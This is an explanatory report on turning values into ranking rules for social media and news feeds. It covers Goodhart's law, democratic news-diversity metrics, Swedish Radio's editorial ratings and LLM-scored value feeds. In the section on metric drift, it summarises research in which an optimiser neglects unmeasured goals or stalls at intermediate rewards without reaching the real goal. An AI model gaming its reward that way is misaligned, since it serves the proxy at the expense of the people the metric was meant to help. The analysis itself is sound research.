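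Milli and colleagues tested only one kind of validity, whether the behaviours related to V as expected. They did not report whether V predicts what users say in surveys, or whether ranking by V leads to fewer complaints. Because they rejected two models for producing implausible results and kept the one that matched their expectations, their test could not reveal a mistake in those expectations.

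The anchor also determines what "value" means. Milli and colleagues advise against using Twitter's "favorite" button as the anchor, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is a better signal, but someone who compulsively opens upsetting notifications may never press it, and the model would then count those notifications as valued.

### When readers see different values in the same post

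A designer can choose an anchor for what a user values, but to build a feed that promotes humility or tolerance, the designer must also identify which posts express them. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X for 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. The values came from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. After some training and a short test, each person rated 30 posts on a scale from 0 to 6. The final dataset covered 5,211 posts.

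People agreed very little. The researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values for the same post. The average correlation was 0.201, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For example, one reader thought a post warning of a huge solar storm showed care for others because it shared useful news, while another focused on the northern lights and the beauty of nature.

The figure is low partly because of how agreement is measured. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and small differences can rearrange the whole ranking. If two readers each see one faint value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other 17. The researchers also had to leave out cases in which both people rated every value zero, even though they agreed perfectly. They therefore recommend using these correlations to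 compare methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

Individuals differed most from the group average on humility and caring, by about 1.6 points each, and least on personal security, by 0.4. Few posts expressed personal security, so most people could give it a zero, and the small difference may not mean that they share a clear idea of it.

Some of the disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between people rather than carelessness, so averaging more ratings would not remove all of it. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value themselves helped to predict whether they saw it in posts. Averaging does still help, as an individual's ratings had a correlation of 0.260 with the average of everyone else's.

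Epstein and colleagues used these differences to personalise the labels. Each participant answered 25 extra questions about posts that earlier raters had disagreed about. For each value, a model combined these answers with the predictions of a language model trained on ratings that people largely agreed on.

| An individual's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.201 |
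| The average of other people's | 0.260 |
| The language model's, the same for everyone | 0.294 |
| The personalised model's | 0.334 |

Personalisation helped, but the shared model accounted for most of the improvement over another person's ratings. The remaining disagreement could be noise or differences that 25 questions cannot capture.

Personalised labels suit some purposes better than others. If a reader asks for more posts about caring, the reader's own idea of caring is probably the right one to use. But a penalty for abuse also affects the person who wrote the post, who could reasonably object to a rule that changes with each viewer and would struggle to appeal against it. For shared rules, a platform still has to choose whose labels to follow.

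### How a metric and its value drift apart

Even a metric that passes every test before launch can fail once an algorithm starts to maximise it. People often sum this up as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about statistical patterns that break down when authorities try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target.

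| Route | How the gap opens | Example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors in their favour | The top posts include many that the model overrates |
| Extremal | The usual link breaks down at extreme values | Two minutes on an article suggests interest, but six hours in the app may not |
| Causal | The operator changes the metric without changing the value | Hiding the "report" button reduces reports |
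| Adversarial | Other people exploit the metric | Creators misspell insults to get a lower toxicity score |

An imperfect metric always produces regressional errors, but a team can estimate them. If true quality and measurement error vary equally, a post that scores four points above average will be only two points better on average, though it is still worth choosing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. A team that has only seen ordinary reading times has no data on what happens when an algorithm pushes them much higher.

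Preventing adversarial failures conflicts with transparency. Outsiders can use X's published weights to judge its priorities, but creators can also see that copied links count for far more than likes. A creator can respond by making better posts or by asking people to copy the link.

The damage from over-optimising a metric depends partly on the size of its rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the metric is wildly wrong. This matters for feeds because a ranker picks a handful of items from thousands. If the metric greatly overrates a few posts, those posts will fill the top places, even if it is accurate for nearly everything else.

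A metric can also fail because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a recommender whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, the result looks like this:

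| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Metric (first two) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed metric that omits something people care about will eventually make them worse off. The main conditions are that the goals compete for limited resources and that the neglected ones can fall far enough to matter. As the metric improves, overall value rises at first, then falls below where it began.

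### When monitoring and revision are enough

Practitioners can reasonably reply that they do not leave a metric fixed forever. Stray and colleagues advise teams to identify what a metric misses and keep monitoring that gap. In the example above, maximising revenue and engagement was the right policy at the start, when both were low. A team that checked regularly could stop maximising them at the middle stage and keep the whole gain.

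Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision can work in theory under three conditions. At each review, people must include in the metric whatever most needs improving at that time. The system must change the world slowly enough for people to react. It must also be efficient, giving up diversity or well-being only when doing so improves something the metric counts. A system that destroyed diversity for no benefit could do great harm before the next review.

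The first requirement is the hardest for a platform. To know when to stop, the team has to notice that well-being is falling, but it left well-being out of the metric because it was so hard to measure. It therefore needs a separate source of evidence that the ranking system does not optimise for, such as occasional surveys or interviews. These can still show that something has gone wrong, even if they are too slow and expensive to use for ranking.

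Small errors in a metric can also have large effects when a system plans ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses metrics that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the metric also gives 0.2 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the system will score highest by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a recommender that earned a little credit for each article opened, and a lot for readers who came to understand an issue, could end up only getting people to open articles. Stray and colleagues note that most recommenders predict only the immediate response, so this failure is more of a risk for newer systems that plan over days or weeks.

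Reviews also have to be timed carefully. They must be frequent enough to catch a drifting metric, but Stray and colleagues estimate that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. A team that revises its metric every month may react to the early effects of one change before the later ones appear, as could have happened with Facebook's clickbait penalty. Revision is most dependable for problems that appear quickly and that the platform can undo, such as a toxicity model that flags friendly swearing, and much less so for slow changes in trust or well-being, where the damage may be done before any survey detects it.

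## How have news organisations turned democratic and editorial values into ranking rules?

News organisations have more to draw on than most platforms when they choose a metric, because editors have always ranked stories by importance and political theorists have long debated what the press owes to citizens. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and their colleagues derived metrics for news feeds from political theory, while Sweden's public radio broadcaster built an algorithm around its editors' judgement.

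### What four models of democracy ask of a feed

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, identifies two main jobs for the media in a democracy, which are to inform citizens and to provide a forum where they meet one another's ideas. A recommender may inform citizens better than a shared front page because it can fit the news to each reader, but this may also weaken the forum. How much that matters depends on one's theory of democracy.

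Under the liberal model, a recommender can keep supplying football and celebrity stories to a reader who opens nothing else. Citizens decide for themselves what they need to know, and their main political task is to vote. The press has to warn them of crises and inform them before elections, but it can do this outside the recommender. It may not deliberately exclude any opinion, but it doesn't have to ensure that each one reaches an audience. A liberal would worry less about a narrow feed than about whether advertisers or political parties influence the recommendations and whether the system correctly identifies what the reader wants. Helberger suggests that a narrow feed can even be an "expertise bubble" that helps specialists learn more about their subject.

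The participatory model expects citizens to play an active part in public life. A participatory recommender would nudge a football fan towards some political news, in a style and at a level that suit them. Readers should see the same main topics, even if the articles differ. Because editors would be overriding readers' habits, Helberger wants them to explain their reasons to the public. She also concedes that nudging raises difficult questions about where information ends and manipulation begins.

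In the deliberative model, people work out what they think by arguing with others. The recommender should therefore show them serious views they have not yet considered, in a calm tone and without favouring a side. Personalisation helps because a system needs some idea of a reader's beliefs to challenge them.

Helberger only touches on the critical model, but *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) develops it further. The model's supporters object that calm, rational debate hides inequality and suits people who already have power. They want the feed to give prominence to marginalised people, including through emotional or provocative content.

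These four do not cover all of democratic theory. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders draws on too narrow a set of liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores agonism, a tradition that treats lasting conflict as a normal part of democracy. This objection applies to *Recommenders with a mission* and similar work.

### Five metrics and their targets

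Vrijenhoek, Helberger and colleagues derived five metrics from the models. At first each metric had its own formula and scale, and most ignored the order of the articles. In *RADio* (2022), Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues rebuilt all five on one formula. Each metric now measures how much the recommendations differ from something else, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Metric | Compares the recommendations with | What the researchers measured |
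|---|---|---|
| Calibration | What the reader has read before | Topic, and difficulty by a readability formula |
| Fragmentation | Another reader's recommendations | Which news events the articles cover |
| Activation | All available articles | Strength of emotion, positive or negative |
| Representation | All available articles | Mentions of politicians and parties |
| Alternative voices | All available articles | Mentions of people from minority and majority groups |

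The models set different targets for these scores.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

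A low calibration score means the feed closely matches the reader's history. "Reflective" representation gives each viewpoint the share it has in the available articles, "equal" gives them all the same share, and "inverse" gives the most space to the viewpoints that usually get the least.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues want each media company to choose a model first, in discussion with its editors, then look up the relevant metrics and decide how to trade them off against accuracy. They consider no model inherently better than another. A company that skips this discussion will probably end up with the liberal model. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) observe in *RADio*, the longer journal version of the work, that most current recommenders follow this model inadvertently because they aim to match personal preferences. These recommenders may not meet even the liberal model, since Helberger's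 version has to reflect free choices, and clicks are weak evidence of those.

### How RADio calculates a score

RADio uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. Write P for the shares in the available articles, Q for the shares in the recommendations and M for the average of the two. The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

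where Σ means adding up the results for every category.

Suppose half of the available columns support the government and half oppose it, but 80% of the recommended ones support it. M is then 65% supporting and 35% opposing. The first sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35), or 0.068. The second is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35), or 0.078. Their average is about 0.073 bits. RADio reports the square root, which has the mathematical properties of a distance, so the score is 0.27.

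That calculation ignores the order of the articles. RADio's full version weights each article by one divided by its rank, so the top article counts ten times as much as the tenth. If the two opposition columns are at the bottom of a list of ten, they make up only 7% of the weighted total and the score rises to 0.42. If they come first and second, they make up 51% and the score falls to 0.01. A newspaper could therefore correct this feed just by reordering its articles.

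### When the same score is good and bad

Now suppose a reader's history is half politics and half sport, and the feed is 80% politics. The proportions are the same as before, so topic calibration is also 0.27 before rank weighting. A liberal editor would see a fault because the feed has moved away from the reader's interests, but a participatory editor might welcome the extra politics.

Representation is more complicated because the models set different targets. In the next example, 80% of mentions in the available articles are of large parties and 20% are of small ones. The table shows how far four possible feeds are from each target, again without rank weighting.

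| Feed (large / small parties) | From reflective target (80/20) | From equal target (50/50) | From inverse target (20/80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 80 / 20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

The 80/20 feed scores perfectly for a participatory newspaper and poorly for a critical one. This table follows the 2020 paper, which changes the target to suit the model, so a lower score is always better. RADio instead compares every feed with the available articles, as in the first column of scores, and a high score counts as a success for the critical model.

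In the first column, a feed that leaves out the small parties scores 0.33, while one that gives them half the places scores 0.27. A critical editor who looked for the highest score would therefore choose the feed that leaves them out. Divergence measures how far a feed has moved but not in which direction. The original formulas for activation and alternative voices did distinguish the two directions, but RADio lost that distinction in exchange for a common scale. A newsroom that uses RADio should therefore check the shares as well as the score.

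### What the metrics found in real data

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried RADio on a public dataset from Microsoft News, which records what a million users saw and clicked in autumn 2019. They tested four neural recommenders trained to predict clicks, along with a random selection and a list of the most popular articles. The random selection diverged most on every metric. Its representation score was 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the neural recommenders.

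The random selection is therefore the best of the six by the critical model's targets, though the researchers sensibly refuse to draw that conclusion. Random choice does not favour minorities, so any difference between its selection and the available articles must come from chance in short lists. The researchers do suggest that the neural recommenders would suit a participatory broadcaster, because their fragmentation and activation are lower than those of the random selection. But their fragmentation was still between 0.88 and 0.90 on a scale that ends at 1, so two readers would have seen few of the same events. The targets are only "low", "medium" and "high", and the researchers give no thresholds for them.

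The measurements behind the scores are also crude. The software counted someone as a minority voice if it recognised their name in an article but could not link it to a Wikipedia page. That rule could include a bank's press officer but exclude a famous campaigner for minority rights. An article that attacks a party counts as representing it. The formula also treats two left-wing parties as no more similar to each other than to a far-right party. The researchers had no correct answers to check their software against, and the 2020 paper had already called for work on the metrics' construct validity.

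Better labels would help, and the formula can use any labels a newsroom supplies. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) extends RADio to media frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. For example, two reports on a budget may name the same ministers, but one may treat the budget as a question of fairness and the other as a question of growth.

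### Shifting a feed towards an editor's target

RADio measures a finished list, so engineers need another method to change it. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender that aims for chosen proportions from the start, and scores it with RADio's metrics on data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Click-trained recommenders were also among the best on several of these metrics after the researchers added a step that reranks for diversity. This result is useful to a newspaper that wants to keep its existing recommender.

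Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe an especially simple way to adjust an existing recommender. Two of the researchers work for Ekstra Bladet's publisher. Their method, called NAILS, takes the probability that a reader will choose each article and multiplies it by

target share of the article's category / share the recommender now gives that category

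It then rescales the results so that each reader's probabilities add up to one. The method assumes that each category keeps the same mix of readers and articles when its overall share changes. The original model does not need retraining.

For example, suppose a recommender gives crime 30% of its total probability and news 10%, while the editors want 15% and 20%. Crime articles get a multiplier of 0.5 and news articles a multiplier of 2. If a reader has a 6% chance of choosing a certain crime story and a 2% chance of choosing a news story, the adjusted figures are 3% and 4%, and the news story moves ahead. For a keen crime reader with chances of 12% and 1%, the adjusted figures are 6% and 2%, so the crime story stays ahead. The newspaper's recommendations as a whole move towards the editors' target, while each reader's ranking still reflects much of their own taste.

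An adjustable parameter, λ, mixes the old and new probabilities. If no rescaling is needed, the news story in the example moves above the crime story only when λ exceeds 0.8.

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on Ekstra Bladet's records, which cover more than a million users and 125,000 articles. They used two targets. The "editorial" target was the mix of categories in the lists of candidate articles that the newspaper's editors had curated, and the uniform target gave every category the same share. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each list one article at a time to match a target. The next table shows how far the category mix of readers' top ten articles was from the target, at the best setting of λ for each method. The distance is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to RADio's measure but has no upper limit. Lower values mean a closer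 match.

| Method | Editorial target: before | After | Uniform target: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAILS, choosing the highest scores | 3.80 | 3.42 | 4.87 | 3.16 |
| NAILS, drawing articles at random by score | 2.06 | 2.03 | 3.89 | 2.51 |
| CaliRec | 3.80 | 0.50 | 4.87 | 0.03 |

For individual readers, CaliRec matched the target far better than NAILS did. NAILS corrects the probabilities across all 155 candidates, but a reader sees only the top ten, which can still be mostly crime. Across all readers' recommendations combined, NAILS came closer than CaliRec to the editorial target, though CaliRec remained closer to the uniform one.

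These two ways of counting can lead to very different feeds. If half of a newspaper's readers see only politics and the other half see only sport, the total is balanced even though no reader's feed is. For representation, Vrijenhoek and colleagues accept balance across the total because, they argue, no single list needs to cover the full range of opinion. Someone who wants readers to meet opposing views would have more reason to measure each list.

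With the editorial target, NAILS also used more of the candidate articles than CaliRec. Its highest-scoring lists together used up to 93%, compared with 88% before the adjustment, while CaliRec used 85% when it matched the target most closely. Moving towards the editorial target made both methods slightly better at predicting clicks, so on this evidence the newspaper would not have to give up accuracy. Moving towards the uniform target generally made predictions worse.

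Neither target fully matches what editors think readers should see. The editorial target records what editors put forward, which may already reflect what they expect people to click. The uniform target gives music and private finance as much room as news, which few editors would want. Category shares are also a poor measure of democratic values, since a feed with the right share of news could quote only one party. The same calculation would work with viewpoints or voices if a newspaper had reliable labels for them. So far the researchers have tested the method only on stored data, leaving live trials to future work.

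### Swedish Radio's ratings

Swedish Radio asked its editors for the labels. Olle Zachrison, then its head of digital news development, described the system in 2020. The broadcaster had about 40 news playlists and websites, including one for each of its 26 local stations, and editors spent many hours reordering the stories on them. According to Autentika, a company that interviewed Zachrison in 2023, Swedish Radio produces about 350 news clips a day.

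Before a clip goes out, an editor rates it in three ways. The first is the size of the story: light, standard, large or extraordinary. The second is how long it will stay relevant, with short for traffic news and long for an investigation. The third rating is for public service value, and it depends on questions such as these:

- Does the story come from a community that the media rarely cover?
- Does it include distinctive voices of people affected?
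- Was the reporter on location?
- Does it convey strong emotion?
- Is it compelling to listen to?
- Did it grow out of contact with listeners?

Software turns the ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the clip is published, so the system balances importance against freshness. Zachrison gives the example of an important story that begins with 25 points. If it lost a hypothetical three points an hour, it would have 13 after four hours, and a new story with 15 would rank above it.

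In September 2020 the local newsrooms began to let the algorithm order their stories. Local editors still rated the stories, partly to avoid a bias towards the big cities. Getting them to use the whole scale was harder than expected, and they rated most stories "standard". Stories with identical ratings can only be sorted by age, so a newsroom that rated everything "standard" would get a chronological feed.

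### How the ratings changed the newsroom

Zachrison was proud that the system encouraged reporters to leave the office more often. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) supports this with an independent ethnography conducted at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023. After the system went live, reporters spent less time at their desks and experimented more with sound, because news that conveyed a sense of place and presence received higher ratings.

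The study concludes that the main effects on the organisation came from the categories, which showed staff what kind of journalism the broadcaster prized, and from the data the ratings produced, rather than from the sorting. Managers could use that data to audit the work continuously and intervene in it. An earlier study of the same project, *Managing Public Service*, found that managers also hoped to standardise how the whole organisation judged news. That aim is hard to reconcile with the decision to leave the ratings to local desks. If managers correct a desk whose ratings look unusual, its editors may learn to rate as head office would.

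Reporters can game the ratings, as they can other metrics. A reporter can earn credit for being on location by recording a few sentences outside the town hall, even if this adds nothing to the story. The editor who gives the rating can refuse the credit, which is a better safeguard than most automatic metrics have. An ethnography of a newsroom cannot show whether listeners became better informed.

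Even so, Swedish Radio's ratings changed what reporters produced, which reranking cannot do. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender can offer only as much diversity as the available articles contain.

### Letting a language model give the ratings

Public service newsrooms from several European countries have taken a similar approach to a larger supply of articles. In YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, scores each article from 0 to 5 on four values:

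- cross-border relevance, meaning that the story matters in more than one country
- a forward-looking approach, which points to constructive answers as well as problems
- diversity, meaning that it includes voices people seldom hear
- in-depth analysis

Editors can read the criteria behind a score and change the score, and their corrections help improve the system. The newsrooms are testing it as a way to preselect content from the thousands of articles they receive each day, far more than their editors could rate by hand.

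A model that reads only the text will miss some of what a Swedish editor knows, such as whether an idea came from a listener or whether the reporter visited the village or phoned, unless the article mentions it. YEP News gives no figures for how often editors change the scores, which would be a useful first check. It also does not specify how the four scores are combined, so it is unclear whether strong analysis can make up for a lack of diverse voices.

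### Comparing the two routes

A newsroom that starts from democratic theory has to state its reasons. If it chooses the deliberative model, it can explain why it wants equal representation and a calm tone, and critics can argue with the choice. Editors' ratings leave more of the reasoning unstated. Swedish Radio rewards strong emotion and rarely covered communities, so its criteria are closest to the participatory and critical models. An editor who favoured the deliberative model would object to giving a story extra points for emotion. Swedish Radio may be right to do so, but its rating form does not show that it has taken a position on a disputed question.

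Editors' ratings are more informative about each story than software that looks for names on Wikipedia. However, editors rate stories one at a time, so five excellent reports about the same flood could fill the top five places. RADio and the methods that aim for target shares are designed for that problem.

Editors could combine the two approaches by labelling stories from rarely covered communities, deciding that these should make up a fifth of recommendations, and using NAILS or CaliRec to move the feed towards that share. They would still have to defend the figure of a fifth, but would no longer depend on a crude proxy for the label. The editors' approach has the stronger practical record so far, because newsrooms have used it daily, while the published tests of the theoretical approach use stored data.

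### Why this may be easier for public service media

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), based partly on interviews with 11 BBC staff and representatives of six other European broadcasters, explains that the law requires public service broadcasters to pursue values such as universality, independence and diversity. They therefore do not have to begin by asking which values to serve. Commercial companies measure success by engagement and time spent, while the broadcasters wanted to reach a wider range of people and be useful to all of them. A broadcaster can therefore accept a small fall in listening time more easily than a company whose advertising income depends on it.

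The supply of items probably matters as much as the mandate. People can rate a few hundred clips a day, and the broadcaster can train and instruct the employees who make them. A social media platform has to rank posts by millions of strangers, some of whom will try to exploit whatever it rewards. It also has no newsroom whose judgement the public has agreed to accept, so users might see a nudge towards political news as manipulation.

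Public service media still find it hard to turn their values into ranking rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that poor and inconsistent metadata (the labels attached to each item) held back attempts to optimise for more than engagement, and that the broadcasters needed a clearer idea of what public service value means online. They had also been losing audiences to commercial rivals, which put pressure on them to adopt similar technology. Vrijenhoek and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that staff at the BBC and the German broadcaster ZDF have written about the difficulty of measuring editorial values. A legal duty to provide diversity does not determine whether the small parties should get 20% of the mentions or half.

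Commercial newspapers fall in between, since they have editors and a limited supply of articles but also need to make money. Ekstra Bladet's publisher helped to develop NAILS, so commercial owners can take part in this kind of research. In the Netherlands, though, *Balancing Needs and Values* (van Es and Nguyen, 2026) found that people involved with news recommenders tended to prioritise technical aspects that met immediate business goals. They did so for practical reasons, not because they were unwilling to explore other values.

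## Can language models rank posts by the values people state?

The newsrooms testing the Public Service Algorithm wrote criteria for a language model to apply to articles. Social media platforms have no editors to write such criteria, but social scientists have spent decades defining values precisely enough to measure them in surveys. Some researchers now give these definitions to a language model, have it score each post, and sort the feed by the scores. With this method, a team no longer needs thousands of labelled examples and a new classifier for each value.

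In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) say that connecting values to a working implementation remains hard, although they credit earlier frameworks, including the synthesis by Stray and colleagues, with outlining how to get from values to algorithms. Their solution is the "societal objective function", a ranking objective that they derive from an established concept in social science.

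### From a survey scale to a prompt

Jia and colleagues started from anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists had recently measured in a study of 32,059 Americans. The measure has eight parts, including dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity), support for political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties.

The original survey measures people's own attitudes, so the researchers had to adapt it to posts. They asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, and wrote rules for rating this from 1 to 3. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling aimed at a party and for emotion or exaggeration. A post got a 1 if it had neither, a 2 if it had one, and a 3 if it had both. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24, and the feed shows posts with low totals first.

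Two of the researchers rated 405 political posts from Facebook by these rules and agreed closely. They then turned the rules into prompts for GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's best model. Each prompt named one attitude, defined it, listed the rules and asked for a rating with a reason. On 200 posts not used to refine the prompts, GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals.

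GPT-4's ratings of individual attitudes were less reliable than its total score. On support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 and the researchers agreed no better than chance. The researchers had given 99% of the posts a 1 on this attitude, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them almost every time, while GPT-4 matched them 72.5% of the time. Jia and colleagues attribute this to how rarely posts support undemocratic practices. The rating rules may also have contributed. They give a 2 to any post with partisan name-calling or strong emotion, even if it mentions no undemocratic practice, and they provide no rating for a post that calmly urges governors to ignore the courts.

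The researchers then tested whether the feed affected its readers. They divided 1,380 supporters of the two main US parties into seven groups. Six groups each read a different feed of 60 political posts, and the seventh read nothing. Afterwards everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a 101-point scale.

| Group | Partisan animosity compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts ranked last | 5.0 points lower |
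| Anti-democratic posts replaced | 4.5 points lower |
| Chronological feed | 4.8 points lower |
| No feed | 8.1 points lower |

The value-based feeds did better than a feed ranked by engagement, but no better than one sorted by time. The result is therefore stronger evidence that engagement ranking does harm than that democratic ranking does good. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. In a second experiment with 558 people, ranking by GPT-4's scores lowered animosity about as much as ranking by the researchers' own scores. Both experiments used feeds that contained only political posts, which by one estimate make up about 2% of posts on Facebook, so the effect in an ordinary feed could be much smaller.

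### Nineteen values and their opposites

Jia and colleagues chose one value for everyone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let people choose from the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, which Epstein and colleagues had used to label posts. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values tend to conflict. Jahanbakhsh's team replaced some of Schwartz's terms with plainer ones.

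| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

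The researchers chose the theory mainly because of this structure. A feed has limited room, so promoting some values means demoting others, and the circle predicts which values people will find hard to combine.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images as well as text, labelled the posts. The prompt contained definitions of all 19 values, two posts the researchers had rated, and the post to be rated. For each value, the model returned a whole number from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly reflected). In one experiment, 94.4% of the 212,663 posts scored above zero on at least one value, though any given value was absent from most posts.

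The researchers checked GPT-4o against about 4,500 posts that several people had already rated for Epstein and colleagues. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the other people's by 1.07 points. Among the individual values, the model did worse than a single person only on novelty, achievement and personal security, by less than 0.2 points each.

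The comparison somewhat favours the model, because an average smooths out individual differences. A model that gives typical ratings will be closer to the average than most people are, while still misjudging what a particular reader sees in a post. People disagree even on simpler tasks. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people picked the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts from a list of ten, and agreed 62.4% of the time.

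### From weights to a ranking

Users give each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The score of a post is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the model's rating for a value and each w is the user's weight. The formula resembles a platform's ranking score, with ratings of values in place of predicted likes and replies. Engagement does not appear in it, except that tied posts keep the order X gave them. But all the posts come from the user's "For You" feed on X, so the platform has already selected them for engagement.

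Suppose a feed contains two posts. In post A, someone announces a promotion and thanks a colleague, and the model scores it 5 for achievement and 1 for caring. In post B, someone organises meals for a sick neighbour, and the model scores it 1 for achievement and 4 for caring.

| Weight on achievement | Weight on caring | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | B |
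| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | A |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 | A |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 3.5 | B |

The first two rows differ by one step on one slider, and that reverses the order. A small labelling error can also change the ranking. If the model had given A a 4 for achievement, the posts in the second row would tie at 2.5. The model's average error is almost a point, so its rankings are unreliable when scores are this close, though it should still separate posts as different as those in the last two rows.

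Adding up the ratings also favours posts that touch on many values. If a user sets every weight to 1, a post that slightly reflects seven values scores 7, while a post devoted entirely to caring scores 6. The formula also cannot represent a conditional preference, such as wanting posts about caring only when they concern politics.

The calculation doesn't use Schwartz's circle. A user can set both tradition and independent thoughts to 1, and the software will add the two without flagging the conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that separate sliders hide some conflicts. Users tended only weakly to set opposing values in different directions, with an average correlation of −0.15 between two values' distance on the circle and the product of their weights.

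### Can people recognise a feed built on their values?

The first experiment tested one value at a time. In March 2025, 141 American users of X answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values and let a browser extension collect posts from their feeds. Each person then saw four pairs of unlabelled 20-post feeds. In each pair, one feed kept X's order and the other ranked the posts by one of the person's most important values. The researchers named the value, defined it, and asked which feed reflected it more.

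The second experiment, in July 2025, gave 250 people the sliders. Each group could move a set number of them, from one to five or all 19, while watching the feed change. People then saw four new pairs of feeds and tried to pick the one in each pair that used their settings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both experiments. The last column of the table below shows how often people must have known the answer if they guessed the rest of the time.

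| Feed ranked by | Correct answers | Answers not due to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One value set with a slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| Several values set with sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

By this estimate, the share of feeds that people really recognise halves when they adjust several values instead of one. The drop comes with the second value, and recognition stays roughly level after that. The researchers first looked for a steady decline and found no significant one, then found the difference between one value and several in an exploratory analysis.

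Some values were much easier to recognise than others. In the first experiment, people picked the right feed 89.7% of the time for caring but only 47.1% of the time for respect, which Schwartz defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others. A respect feed may be hard to recognise because readers would have to notice that upsetting posts are missing.

X's ranking may also already reflect some of what users want. People who could use all 19 sliders answered correctly 61.0% of the time when the alternative was X's feed. A separate group of 37 people, who compared their feeds with a random order instead, answered correctly 69.4% of the time.

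### How different the feeds were

For the 47 people who could use every slider, the researchers compared 188 feeds with X's order for the same posts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06. Ignoring ties, two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

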